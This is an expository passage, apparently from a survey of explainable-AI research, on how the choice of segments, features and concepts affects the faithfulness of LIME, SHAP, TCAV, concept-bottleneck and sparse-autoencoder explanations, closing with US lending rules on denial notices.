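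The code could rank first on a quarter of the pages even if the fall without it is only 3.2 points, because LIME's coefficients describe pages with about half the regions blacked out. The code may be one of the few clues left on those pages. On an intact page, the rest of the text may be enough to keep the output the same without it. On test pages to which Larson and Leach could not assign one clear category, their image networks lost between 11.6 and 18.3 points without the codes, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 points on the other pages. An explanation that misses the code would therefore mislead most on the ambiguous pages, where a user is most likely to ask for one.

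### Photographs, blood cells and time series

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) had compared segmentations earlier in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, using a network that detects malaria in images of blood cells. For 85 infected cells that the network had classified correctly, they measured the overlap (shared area divided by combined area) between LIME's top superpixel and the area that a person had marked as the sign of infection. The average overlap was 0.52 with the Quickshift algorithm's default settings, 0.86 with Felzenszwalb, 0.96 with SLIC and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed. Tuning Quickshift raised its overlap to 0.89, so the settings mattered more than the choice among the tuned algorithms.

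These figures measure plausibility. Schallner and colleagues tuned the superpixels to increase the overlap with the marked areas, which favours regions shaped like parasites whether or not the network responds to parasites. If the network had relied partly on the colour of the whole cell, none of the scores would have shown it. The study does show that the highlighted area can change greatly while the network and image stay the same.

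Pihlgren and Främling (2024) ran a much larger comparison, in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, to find out which step of an explanation method matters most. They split methods such as LIME and SHAP into their parts and recombined the parts into more than 300 pipelines, varying the regions, the rule for choosing which regions to hide, the number of altered images and the formula that turns scores into attributions. They ran every pipeline on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, which took close to a billion queries, and scored the explanations with the symmetric relevance gain described earlier, in percent.

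They compared a grid of 49 squares with SLIC set to produce about 49 superpixels, so the number of regions hardly differed. For the four formulas they tested with every sampling rule, average scores on the grid ranged from 14.6 for SHAP to 15.8 for RISE. Switching to SLIC raised each formula's score by 2.2 to 2.9 points, so the choice of regions affected scores about twice as much as the choice of formula.

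Sampling mattered more than either, and hiding regions at random worked better, even for SHAP. With thousands of altered images and regions hidden at random, the four formulas scored between 24.0 and 25.8. They scored between 14.7 and 18.8 when the sampling began with images that were almost intact or almost empty, as Kernel SHAP's usually does.

The formula did matter when there were few altered images. With 50 random ones, LIME and SHAP scored 6.8, while the two formulas based on simple averages scored 16.0. This is probably because a surrogate for 49 regions has 50 coefficients, counting the constant, so it can fit 50 scores exactly and has no extra data to average out the noise.

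Pihlgren and Främling also faded each hidden region towards its edges and used the fading to give every pixel its own attribution. This raised average scores by 0.5 to 2.8 points, depending on the regions and the formula. Part of the gain may come from the test itself, because it removes pixels within a region in an arbitrary order unless a pixel-level map sets that order.

SLIC did better than a grid on photographs, but on documents the 16-cell grid had better consistency, fit and insertion than SLIC. The reason may be that colour boundaries often follow the outlines of objects in a photograph, but separate ink from paper on a scanned page. This is a guess, because the documents experiment did not keep the number of regions equal.

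Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compared eight ways of cutting recordings into stretches of time, which were their explanation features. The recordings included hand movements and the brightness of stars. Using four classifiers and five datasets, they concluded that the number of stretches mattered more than the method of placing the cuts. Equal lengths usually did as well as the specialised algorithms, mostly because those algorithms produced similar cuts. On the star data, however, some algorithms produced a mixture of very long and very short stretches, and the best algorithm depended on how the test filled in the removed values.

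### Why scores are hard to compare between segmentations

A better score for one segmentation doesn't necessarily mean that its explanation is more faithful, because the number and size of the regions also affect the score. Suppose a network outputs 1 for a page if a small code is visible and 0 otherwise, and that the code lies inside one region. A perfect explanation ranks that region first. If the deletion test removes one region at a time, the output falls from 1 to 0 at the first step, and the area under the curve is 1/(2d) with d regions. That is 0.125 with 4 regions and 0.005 with 100. Both rankings are perfect, but the second scores 25 times better. The second does locate the code more precisely, but the test was supposed to measure whether the ranking is right.

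More regions can also make the scores worse. Suppose the boundaries cut the code into m pieces, all of which must be visible for the network to recognise it. If LIME hides each region with a probability of one half and weights all altered pages equally, the best linear surrogate has a fit of

R² = m / (2ᵐ − 1)

The R² of the linear explanation is 1 when the code is uncut, 0.67 when it is cut into two pieces, 0.43 for three and 0.16 for five, although the network is equally simple in every case. With five pieces, the whole code is visible in only one of every 32 altered pages, so repeated runs will also disagree more about which pieces matter.

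A high fit may be partly due to chance. A regression with 300 coefficients, fitted to 1,000 altered pages, explains about 30% of the variation even in pure noise. In the table for documents, the fit rises from 0.244 to 0.285 as the added grid grows from 100 cells to 300, while consistency falls from 0.763 to 0.615. Chance fitting would produce this pattern. Measuring R² on altered pages not used to fit the surrogate would remove the problem.

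Region size causes another distortion, which may explain the oddest row of the table. When Telnoff and colleagues used text boxes alone, the paper around the text belonged to no region. Adding it as a single region left the local fit almost unchanged, but insertion fell from 0.764 to 0.179 and deletion rose from 0.031 to 0.359. Taken literally, these scores mean that removing the most important regions first lowers the classifier's score less than removing the least important ones first.

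Suppose blank paper covers 80% of a page and text covers 20%, and the network recognises the page only if both are visible, so neither matters more. If the curves plot the score against the share of the page restored or removed, with straight lines between steps, ranking the paper first gives an insertion area of 0.1 and a deletion area of 0.4. Ranking the text first gives 0.4 and 0.1. The second ranking looks far better only because its first step is shorter. The scores of 0.179 and 0.359 could have arisen similarly, with the paper ranked near the top.

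Papadeas and colleagues propose a partial correction for size. Their tests remove single points in time, so each point needs an attribution. The usual practice is to give every point the attribution of its whole stretch, but they divide that attribution by the length of the stretch. For example, points in a 60-point stretch with an attribution of 6 would normally rank above points in a 10-point stretch with an attribution of 4. After division, points in the longer stretch have 0.1 each and those in the shorter one have 0.4, so the order reverses. The correction raised the scores in most cases, especially where lengths were very uneven, and made practically no difference where they were equal.

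The number of regions can also change how much information is lost when a region is hidden. Sokol and Flach divided 100 photographs into between 5 and 40 superpixels, hid random sets of them, and recorded how far the probability of the network's original answer moved. Filling the hidden regions with black, white, pink or another single colour had similar effects at every number of regions. Filling each region with its own mean colour had a smaller effect, and the gap grew with the number of regions. Small regions are already nearly uniform, so replacing them with their average changes little. LIME uses the mean colour by default, so it removes less information when superpixels are finer, which confounds comparisons between coarse and fine superpixels.

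A fairer comparison would remove the same small units, such as single pixels or fixed blocks, for every segmentation, and include the parts of the input that a segmentation leaves out. It would also report the score of a random ranking of the same regions, since that score depends on the number and size of the regions. Even then, Pihlgren and Främling doubt that a single score can compare maps of different kinds, because people interpret a large highlighted region differently from a heatmap or a set of edges.

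### Age bands and racial categories

In tabular data, changing the explanation features usually means recoding a column. Hwang and colleagues did this with age in survey data on 46,144 people in Virginia. Their classifier, built from many decision trees, predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They divided age into bands of equal width or bands with equal numbers of people, and compared the SHAP attributions with those for exact age.

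When age was split into few bands, its average attribution was smaller, and it ranked first for a smaller share of people, than when it was split into many. With 5 or 10 bands, its rank changed by as many as 20 places for some people. (The data have eight features, but the ranking is longer because each value of a categorical feature gets its own yes/no column.) Among people for whom exact age had ranked first, age often dropped three to five places.

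They also recoded race, which had four categories: White, Black, Asian and Other. Each new version kept one category and merged the other three. In every version, the average attribution of race was smaller than with all four categories. When White was kept, the average fell only slightly, but far fewer people had race as their top feature. When Asian was kept, both measures fell substantially, but among the few people for whom race still ranked first, its average attribution was larger than before.

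Hwang and colleagues conclude that SHAP is highly sensitive to how features are represented. But they trained a new classifier for each version of the data, so the classifier changed along with the explanation. A classifier that receives age only as a band such as "below 50" must treat a 25-year-old and a 45-year-old alike unless other columns distinguish them. If age then gets a smaller attribution, that may accurately reflect the classifier's reduced reliance on age. A classifier that receives race only as "Asian" or "not Asian" has no direct way to treat Black and White applicants differently.

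The experiments therefore show that a routine decision about data can change what a company reports about age or race, but they can't show how much of the change is a distortion, because the retrained classifiers may themselves differ. To measure the distortion, one could explain the same classifier, trained on exact age, once with exact age and once with age bands, as in the earlier example of Ann's loan application. One could also check whether the retrained classifiers make different predictions, and for whom.

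Yes/no columns cause another problem, which doesn't depend on retraining. Hwang and colleagues describe a medical classifier with separate columns for "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no". An explanation may count a non-smoker's low risk twice, once for each column. Suppose each column lowers the risk score by 1 point and exercise lowers it by 1.5. Exercise ranks first when the smoking columns are listed separately, but below smoking when their contributions are added to make 2 points. Hwang and colleagues add up the columns for race for this reason. But if the software fills in the columns separately, it will still query the classifier about people who are both smokers and non-smokers, or neither. Changing the columns together avoids these impossible inputs.

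### Choosing features

Sokol and Flach argue that the features determine which question an explanation answers. For example, an explanation that uses paragraphs as features can show whether the score depends on the second paragraph, but not whether it depends on a code inside that paragraph. They therefore recommend choosing features for the particular use instead of accepting the software's defaults. For tabular data, they suggest splitting numeric features into bands at the values where the classifier's output changes.

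A decision tree can find such boundaries because it repeatedly splits the data into groups with similar outputs. Sokol and Flach compared trees with the usual division of every column into quarters. On a dataset of house prices, quartering produced 441 occupied combinations of bands, but a tree with 80 groups had more uniform prices within its groups. On a diabetes dataset, the tree needed 224 groups to do better than the 428 combinations from quartering. Sokol and Flach used the true outcomes in place of a classifier's predictions, so the test shows that trees can find such boundaries but doesn't measure whether an explanation is faithful. Better boundaries also don't prevent the cancellation described earlier, which can make a band's coefficient vanish.

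Other guidance starts from the needs of the people who read the explanations. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) draws on projects in five fields. In one, social workers used a linear model with more than 400 features to help decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The model was about as simple as such a model can be, but the social workers still struggled with entries such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Most of their confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation.

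Zytek and colleagues recommend stating a category once instead of listing yes/no columns, showing values in their original units, and using meaningful age bands, such as infant, toddler and teenager. They also suggest combining related features, such as by totaling referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse. These changes make a list easier to read, but each can hide information. For example, if the model gives weight to only one kind of referral, an attribution for the total doesn't show which.

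They acknowledge that explaining a model with anything other than its own features may make the explanation less faithful, and that someone could exploit this deliberately. In their example, a model raises the predicted risk of reoffending for Black defendants, and its developer includes race in a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors".

Their advice to use features that users find meaningful is harder to reconcile with faithfulness. The child-welfare model lowered the risk score when both parents' dates of birth were missing, and one expert objected that they could not "imagine" this being protective. A list of only the features that made sense to the experts would have left this one out, and nobody would have questioned it. A model's most questionable features are often the ones that make the least sense to its users, so this rule tends to remove the features that auditors most need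 to find. The advice is better suited to choosing the inputs of a new model, where dropping a feature also stops the model from using it directly.

Letting people draw the regions of an image raises the same difficulty. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) presents a version of LIME in which the user outlines an object and the software divides the inside and the outside into regions separately. In a study, 20 participants rated it above ordinary LIME on every question and particularly liked choosing their own regions. The study recorded opinions, so it doesn't show that participants found more faults in the network. Hryniewska and colleagues warn that people won't outline something they don't expect to matter, such as a lesion they have overlooked.

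Their tool also lets the user change the colour, shape or position of the outlined object and query the network again. In one test, a network gave a skin lesion in a photograph a 55% probability of being an ordinary mole. After they changed the lesion's colour, the network classified it as a different kind of growth with 99.8% probability. A list of regions could have shown that the lesion mattered, but not that its colour did. However, the tool reveals the effect of colour only if the user thinks to change it.

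With tables, one can keep both kinds of features by calculating attributions for the columns the model uses, then adding them up into readable groups. With SHAP, the group totals still sum to the score minus the baseline. A reader who doubts a group's total can look at the attributions of its columns. Without that option, the total can mislead, since attributions of 3 and −3 add up to 0.

With images, the user can choose regions that make sense to people and cover the rest with a grid. Telnoff and colleagues did this with text boxes and 16 grid cells, which gave margins, ruled lines and logos their own features. When the grid was added to the text boxes, consistency fell from 0.933 to 0.843, local fit from 0.557 to 0.328 and insertion from 0.764 to 0.522. Choosing features by these scores would therefore favor text boxes alone, even though they leave out most of the page.

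## Concepts named by people and features extracted from the classifier

A concept can capture a sepia tint, which a list of image regions cannot. Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. Researchers treat a concept such as "striped" as a direction in the space of those numbers. The further an image's activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the network represents the image as striped. Some methods test concepts that people have already named, so the list is again fixed in advance. Others first extract concepts from the activations and then name them.

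### Testing a named concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, the concept test that Adebayo and colleagues later tried on X-ray classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as 30 photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
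3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the examples, is the concept activation vector v.
4. For each photograph of a class, such as zebras, calculate how fast the class score rises as the activations move along v.

If z stands for the activations and h for the rest of the network, which turns z into the class score, the quantity in step 4 is

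sensitivity = ∇h(z) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which this is positive. Even a random set of examples produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The concept doesn't have to occupy a particular part of the image or be one of the classifier's labels. For example, a collection of sepia photographs would be enough to test for a sepia tint. Kim and colleagues confirmed that stripes mattered for "zebra" and the colour red for "fire engine" in two widely used networks.

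But the vector v represents whatever distinguishes the examples, which may not be what the user had in mind. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" concept, the top three showed pinstripes. Suppose a layer has only two activations, one for stripes and one for grass, and the score for "zebra" equals the grass activation. If most of the striped examples happen to show grass, v might be (0.8, 0.6). The gradient is (0, 1), so the sensitivity is 0.6 for every photograph, and "striped" gets the maximum score of 1 even though the zebra score doesn't depend on the stripe activation. Repeating the procedure doesn't catch this, because it changes only the random photographs and keeps the same striped examples.

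Removing the concept doesn't catch it either. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, remove a concept by moving the activations to the nearest point that contains none of it:

z − (v · z / v · v) v

For a photograph with grass but no stripes, the activations change from (0, 5) to (−2.4, 3.2). The score for "zebra" falls from 5 to 3.2, which seems to confirm that stripes mattered. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes such entangled vectors as a general risk. It adds that a concept's vector can depend on where the concept appears in the image and may have different effects in different layers.

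Even with a clean vector, the user can't tell which concepts they left out. If the classifier's score were 0.01 × stripes + 5 × grass, "striped" would again get a TCAV score of 1, because the method counts only the sign of each sensitivity. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that ten concepts could all have high scores and still explain very little of the classifier's output. Counting signs also makes the TCAV score unstable when sensitivities are close to zero. *α-TCAV* (2026) shows that the score's variance can be large, and that averaging over many vectors reduces it but takes more computation.

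### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model builds the named concepts into the classifier. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) splits the computation into f(g(x)), where g predicts the concepts from the input x and f predicts the label from those predictions. For a knee X-ray, g might score signs such as bone spurs, and f would use those scores to predict the severity of arthritis. Because f receives only the concept scores, unnamed features seem unable to affect the label. These models made about as few errors as ordinary networks.

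However, a concept score is a number, and a number can carry more than the answer to one yes/no question. Suppose g gives these scores for "bone spurs":

| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Bone spurs present | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Bone spurs absent | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so g detects bone spurs perfectly. But each score also identifies the scanner. If severe cases in the training data mostly came from scanner A, f can learn to answer "severe" at 0.9 and 0.4, and "mild" at 0.6 and 0.1. The classifier then relies only on the scanner, while its explanation lists only bone spurs. If a doctor corrects a score from 0.6 to 0.9, the diagnosis changes from mild to severe, although both scores mean that bone spurs are present.

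Researchers call this leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still lists it as a problem that makes the concepts harder to interpret and corrections to them less effective. One way to detect it is to compare how well the true and the predicted concepts predict the label. In a toy experiment in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. If predicted concepts do clearly better, the extra accuracy must come from something besides the concepts.

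How much extra information leaks through the concept scores depends partly on how g and f are trained. In joint training, g and f learn together, so errors in predicting the label push g to include anything that helps f. In sequential training, g learns the concepts first and f then learns from g's scores. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts, which are all 0 or 1, so it never learns to use the difference between 0.9 and 0.6. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes that independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to be less accurate, because in use f receives imperfect scores that were absent from its training. Sequential training avoids that mismatch and reduces leakage, but a scanner that makes bone spurs harder to see could still lower their score, which would then carry information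 about the scanner.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes leakage to ordinary training, which ensures that one can predict the concept from its score but doesn't limit what else the score contains. The paper's alternative also requires that one can predict the score from the concept. The scores in the table would fail this requirement, since the score can be either 0.9 or 0.6 when bone spurs are present.

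High accuracy is no evidence that a bottleneck uses its concepts as named, because with enough concepts, f can be accurate even if the scores don't measure those concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a linear f can be accurate even when the concept scores are random mixtures of the activations. Suppose the original classifier computes 3p + q from two activations, and someone names p + q "wings" and p − q "beak". Since 2(p + q) + (p − q) = 3p + q, a model that uses these two concepts can reproduce the original exactly. Its explanation would be that wings matter twice as much as the beak, whatever p and q represent.

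### How much of the accuracy the concepts recover

Yeh and colleagues proposed a completeness score for any set of concepts. It measures how much of the classifier's accuracy survives when the later layers receive only what the concepts contain:

η = ( max_g P[ y = argmax h(g(c(x))) ] − a ) / ( P[ y = argmax f(x) ] − a )

Here c(x) is the list of concept scores for input x, and y is the true label. The function g, unrelated to the g of a bottleneck, maps the concept scores back to activations, and h is the rest of the original network. In practice, g is a small network trained for this purpose. The accuracy of random guessing is a, so η is 0 when the concepts alone do no better than guessing. If the classifier f is right 90% of the time, guessing 10%, and the concepts alone 70%, then η = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

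The score depends on the whole set of concepts, so it can detect a missing concept, which TCAV can't. In Yeh and colleagues' example, the output depends on whether an odd number of m independent yes/no concepts are present. With all m concepts, η is 1, but leaving out any one makes the output unpredictable and lowers η to 0.

As with AXE, the warning is much weaker if a listed concept is closely correlated with the missing one. In the earlier example, the classifier accepts a case exactly when h is 1, and h agrees with a in 90% of cases. If the true labels match the classifier's decisions, a list containing only a allows 90% accuracy. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a formula for this accuracy that avoids training g when the concept and the output are both yes/no. If outputs count as 1 and −1, the accuracy is ½ plus half the average absolute value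 of the mean output for each value of the concept, here ½ + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9. The completeness is then (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, although changing a never changes a decision.

The score also compares predictions made from the concepts with the true labels instead of the classifier's outputs. If the classifier and these predictions are each right 80% of the time but wrong on different cases, η is 1 even though they often disagree.

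### Extracting concepts from activations

In extraction, an algorithm derives the list of concepts from the classifier's activations, instead of people writing it. An early method, ACE, cuts images into superpixels of several sizes and groups the pieces that produce similar activations. One group might contain car tyres and another windows. ACE uses the classifier only to group the pieces, so cutting the images still causes the same segmentation problems.

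Methods called ICE and CRAFT use non-negative matrix factorization. Let A be a table with one row per image and one column per activation. The algorithm looks for two smaller tables such that

A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a pattern of activations that serves as a concept, and U records how much of each concept each image contains. No entry in either matrix is negative, so the method describes every image as a sum of parts. A person then names each concept by looking at the images that contain the most of it.

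A sparse autoencoder uses a much longer list of features, of which only a few should be active at once. For activations z it computes

aⱼ = max(0, vⱼ · z + bⱼ)

for each feature j, and then rebuilds z as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per feature, with the aⱼ as weights. Training rewards it for rebuilding z accurately with few active features.

All these methods lose some information when they compress or reconstruct the activations, and even a small loss can change the score substantially. Suppose an image's activations (z₁, z₂) are (10, 0.1) and the reconstruction is (10, 0). The reconstruction keeps 99.99% of the squared length, but if the next layer computes the score as 0.01z₁ + 100z₂, the score falls from 10.1 to 0.1.

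Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, found such losses in practice. They took images that a ResNet-34 network had classified correctly, replaced the activations with reconstructions and ran the rest of the network. With CRAFT's reconstructions, the network still recognised only 40% of the trains. Their own method, FACE, adds a term to the factorization that penalizes changes in the network's output:

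½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL( h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the class probabilities before and after reconstruction are equal. A small value limits how far they can differ. At 0.02, for example, the absolute differences across all classes add up to at most √(2 × 0.02), or 0.2. With this term, the network kept its correct answers for every class tested. The concepts also changed. For rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head first, while FACE ranked the fur on the body first.

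FACE preserves the classifier's output, as expected, because it was trained to do so. Preserving the output removes one source of omission, but it doesn't guarantee that each concept has a single meaning. If every picture of a train also shows rails, one concept covering both can preserve every prediction, and a person looking at the pictures may name it just "train".

### Rebuilding the scores from the explanation

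Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested whether a reader could work out the classifier's scores from an extracted explanation. Such an explanation lists how much of each concept an image contains and how important the concept is for a class. Kumar and Ahuja multiply the two numbers for each concept, add the products, and compare the total with the classifier's score for that class. Their main measure, SURF, is half the sum of the differences in probability over all classes. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 at worst.

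They tested the measure on the weights of the classifier's own final layer, which must be a perfect explanation. The error was 0 for this explanation, 0.86 when they randomised the importance values, and 0.88 when they randomised the concepts as well. The usual way of estimating completeness failed the same test, recovering the classifier's top class for 9% of images with the perfect explanation but 98% with the random one. Completeness is defined using the best possible translation of an explanation back into activations. A good translation exists for the perfect explanation, so the problem is probably in how the small network learns it. A low completeness score may therefore reflect poor training instead of a missing concept.

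Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven extraction methods on a ResNet-50 that recognises objects, with five concepts per class:

| Method | How it finds concepts | Error (SURF) | Same top class | Rank correlation of class scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Sparse features | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.37 |
| HU-MCD | Groups of directions, from regions cut by a segmentation network | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.15 |
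| MCD | Groups of directions | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.15 |
| ICE | Matrix factorization | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.09 |
| CRAFT | Repeated matrix factorization | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.07 |
| ConceptSHAP | Maximising completeness | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.01 |
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.00 |

They conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder assigned about a fifth of the probability to the wrong classes. As concepts were added, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, while several other methods hardly improved or got worse.

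The conclusion is fair if readers are meant to add up the contributions, but it is harsh on methods that use importance differently. CRAFT's importance values estimate how much of the variation in a score a concept accounts for, so one wouldn't expect them to work as coefficients. Most of the methods also find a class's concepts using only pictures of that class, so they can explain why a photograph scores high for "piano" and still misjudge its score for "crab". This would explain why, in the middle of the table, the top class is almost always right but the other scores are not.

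### Attributions for autoencoder features

Once an autoencoder has produced a list of features, one can apply SHAP to them as to any others. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, a language model, and an autoencoder that turns the activations of one layer into 32,768 features. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, on these features to tell whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and it was right 76% of the time. They then used SHAP to attribute the probe's score to the features.

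To measure causal effects, they raised one feature at a time at the last word of the sentence, rebuilt the activations, and continued running GPT-2. They recorded how much this changed GPT-2's relative scores for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. They tested all 116 features that the probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences. The table gives the rank correlations with the measured effects, ignoring the sign of the effect under "importance" and including it under "direction".

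| Probe | Method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Small neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

SHAP ranked features by importance better than chance, but it did not predict whether a feature made GPT-2 more positive or more negative. With the neural-network probe, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed with one another much more closely (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

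The failure on direction probably occurred because Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, this average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean activation in those sentences and its mean in 100 reference sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is small and its sign is largely due to chance. When Xie and Al-Moubayed instead compared attributions for single sentences with the effect of switching off active features, the correlation for direction was 0.14, which is still weak but better than the −0.31 for the averaged attributions.

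SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions changed GPT-2. A probe can use information that the language model doesn't use, so the low correlations may be partly due to the probe. Every comparison also started from the rebuilt activations, to separate the effect of an edit from the autoencoder's errors. As a result, the test can't detect an influence that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, because that influence is missing both before and after the edit.

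Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran a test on sentences they had edited themselves. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the features that had changed from the others with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUC was 0.52, barely above chance.

### Building the features into the model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that such methods struggle because they look for structure that ordinary training never asked the model to have. They propose to train the model with the explanation built in. The idea is older. In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, described classifiers of the form

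f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + …

where each hⱼ(x) is the amount of a learned concept, and θⱼ(x) is its weight for this input. Training keeps the weights nearly constant across similar inputs, so that one can read them like the coefficients of a linear model.

Shi and colleagues adapted the bottleneck to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One part scores an image on a list of concepts, and another scores the name of a class on the same list. To measure how well the image matches the class, the model multiplies the two scores for each concept and adds the products. No separate layer learns how to combine the concepts for each class, which removes the bypass in the "wings" and "beak" example. The model was on average 3.9 percentage points less accurate than CLIP when trained on the given dataset, and 9.8 points less accurate without that training.

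This design can still leak. Training fits the concept scores to the class label as well as to the concept labels, as in joint training. The concept labels may also reveal the class, because they come from an object detector that searches each training image only for the concepts listed for its class. If "whiskers" is on the list for cats but not for seals, no seal image gets that label, and the model may learn to score "whiskers" by whether the image shows a cat.

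Madsen and colleagues work on a much larger scale. Their Steerling-8B is a language model with eight billion parameters that fills in hidden words, so it is a classifier whose classes are the possible words. Just before the output, it splits its activations into three parts that add up exactly:

score of a word = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The named part uses more than 33,000 concepts, which other language models helped compile from millions of documents. The unnamed part has three times as many, which the model learns by itself to cover what the named ones miss. Training also makes it meaningful to turn a word "off", because the model is constantly trained on texts with hidden words. An input with a word removed is therefore not off-distribution for this model, though it would be for most classifiers.

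They argue that this reduces performance only slightly. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. In smaller models, the named and unnamed concepts together accounted for more of the prediction as training compute grew. In Steerling-8B, they accounted for 87.6% of it.

That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it can be high even when a reader can understand little of the score. If the named concepts contributed 2 points to a word's score, the unnamed ones 6 and the remainder 1, the figure would be 0.89, but a reader could understand only 2 of the 9 points. Madsen and colleagues could have raised it to 1 by dropping the remainder, but they kept the remainder because the model performed much worse without it.

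They acknowledge that the exact sum doesn't prevent leakage either. In their example, a concept named "sports" also contains hidden information about gender. The sum then correctly gives the effect of changing that concept, but the name describes only part of what the concept contains. To limit leakage, they fed the true concepts into the model for part of the training, much as in independent training, but the named and unnamed parts still began to overlap late in training.

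The concepts do influence the output. Madsen and colleagues pushed a version of the model from late in training towards 72 random concepts, one at a time, and had another language model grade the texts from 0 to 2. The concept came through more strongly (1.07) than when they asked for it in the prompt (0.91), but the quality of the writing fell from 1.59 to 0.97. The design also explains only the final step, since it shows that "sports" raised a word's score but not what in the earlier layers activated "sports".

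A model built this way also can't explain a different classifier already in use. A bank or hospital would have to replace its classifier, and the explanations would then describe the replacement.

### Names and remainders

Unlike a fixed list, extraction can find a feature that nobody thought to include. But a direction in activation space explains nothing to a reader until someone names it. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) calls this its main limitation, because people have to inspect the images for each concept, which is impractical when there are many. Language models can suggest names for text features, but when Li and colleagues examined ways of measuring how understandable a feature is, they rejected the score based on a language model as unreliable. They got more consistent results by measuring the similarity between the words that activate a feature most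 strongly.

People can also give a feature a convincing but wrong name. Suppose a feature responds to the small identification code on scanned pages, and the twenty pages that activate it most are all invoices. Most people would name it "invoice". Inspecting more of the top pages wouldn't reveal the mistake if they all have both the code and an invoice layout. One could instead erase the code from those pages and add it to other kinds of document, then see whether the feature responds to the code or the layout.

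There is also no single correct list of features to name. Madsen and colleagues, who are promoting a rival design, cite research in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features, and in which random versions matched trained ones on some standard tests. A feature named in one run may therefore be missing from the next.

The other difficulty is that ICE, MCD and HU-MCD account for the full class score only by including a remainder, the part that the extraction fails to rebuild, which nobody can interpret and the explanation doesn't show. Extraction therefore doesn't solve the problem of omitted features, because the remainder is still left out and the names given to the extracted features may be wrong.

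This is still progress, because one can measure a remainder but not the influence of an omitted feature that never changes during a test. An explanation built on extracted features can show how much of a score comes from features with tested names, from unnamed features and from the remainder. If the unlisted h in the earlier example has its own direction in the activations, its 4 points would appear under the unnamed features or in the remainder. But if h always occurs with a in the data used for extraction, the algorithm may combine them into a single feature, which a person may then name after a.

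## Explanations in lending and medicine

US law requires lenders to explain why they turn people down. A lender that uses a complex model has to translate dozens of inputs into a few reasons an applicant can understand, and it usually chooses the possible reasons before it sees the application. Clinicians face a related problem when software highlights part of an X-ray to explain a diagnosis.

### What a denial notice must contain

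Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending. It requires a lender that refuses credit either to give its principal reasons or to tell applicants that they can request them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, says in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason.

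This amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness, and lenders can realistically meet it because a notice can omit minor factors. The CFPB advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. But omitting a main reason breaks the rule, even if the other reasons look sensible. The lender must name the real factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, such as the age of an applicant's car. Zytek and colleagues' advice to use features that people find meaningful could lead a lender to drop such a factor.

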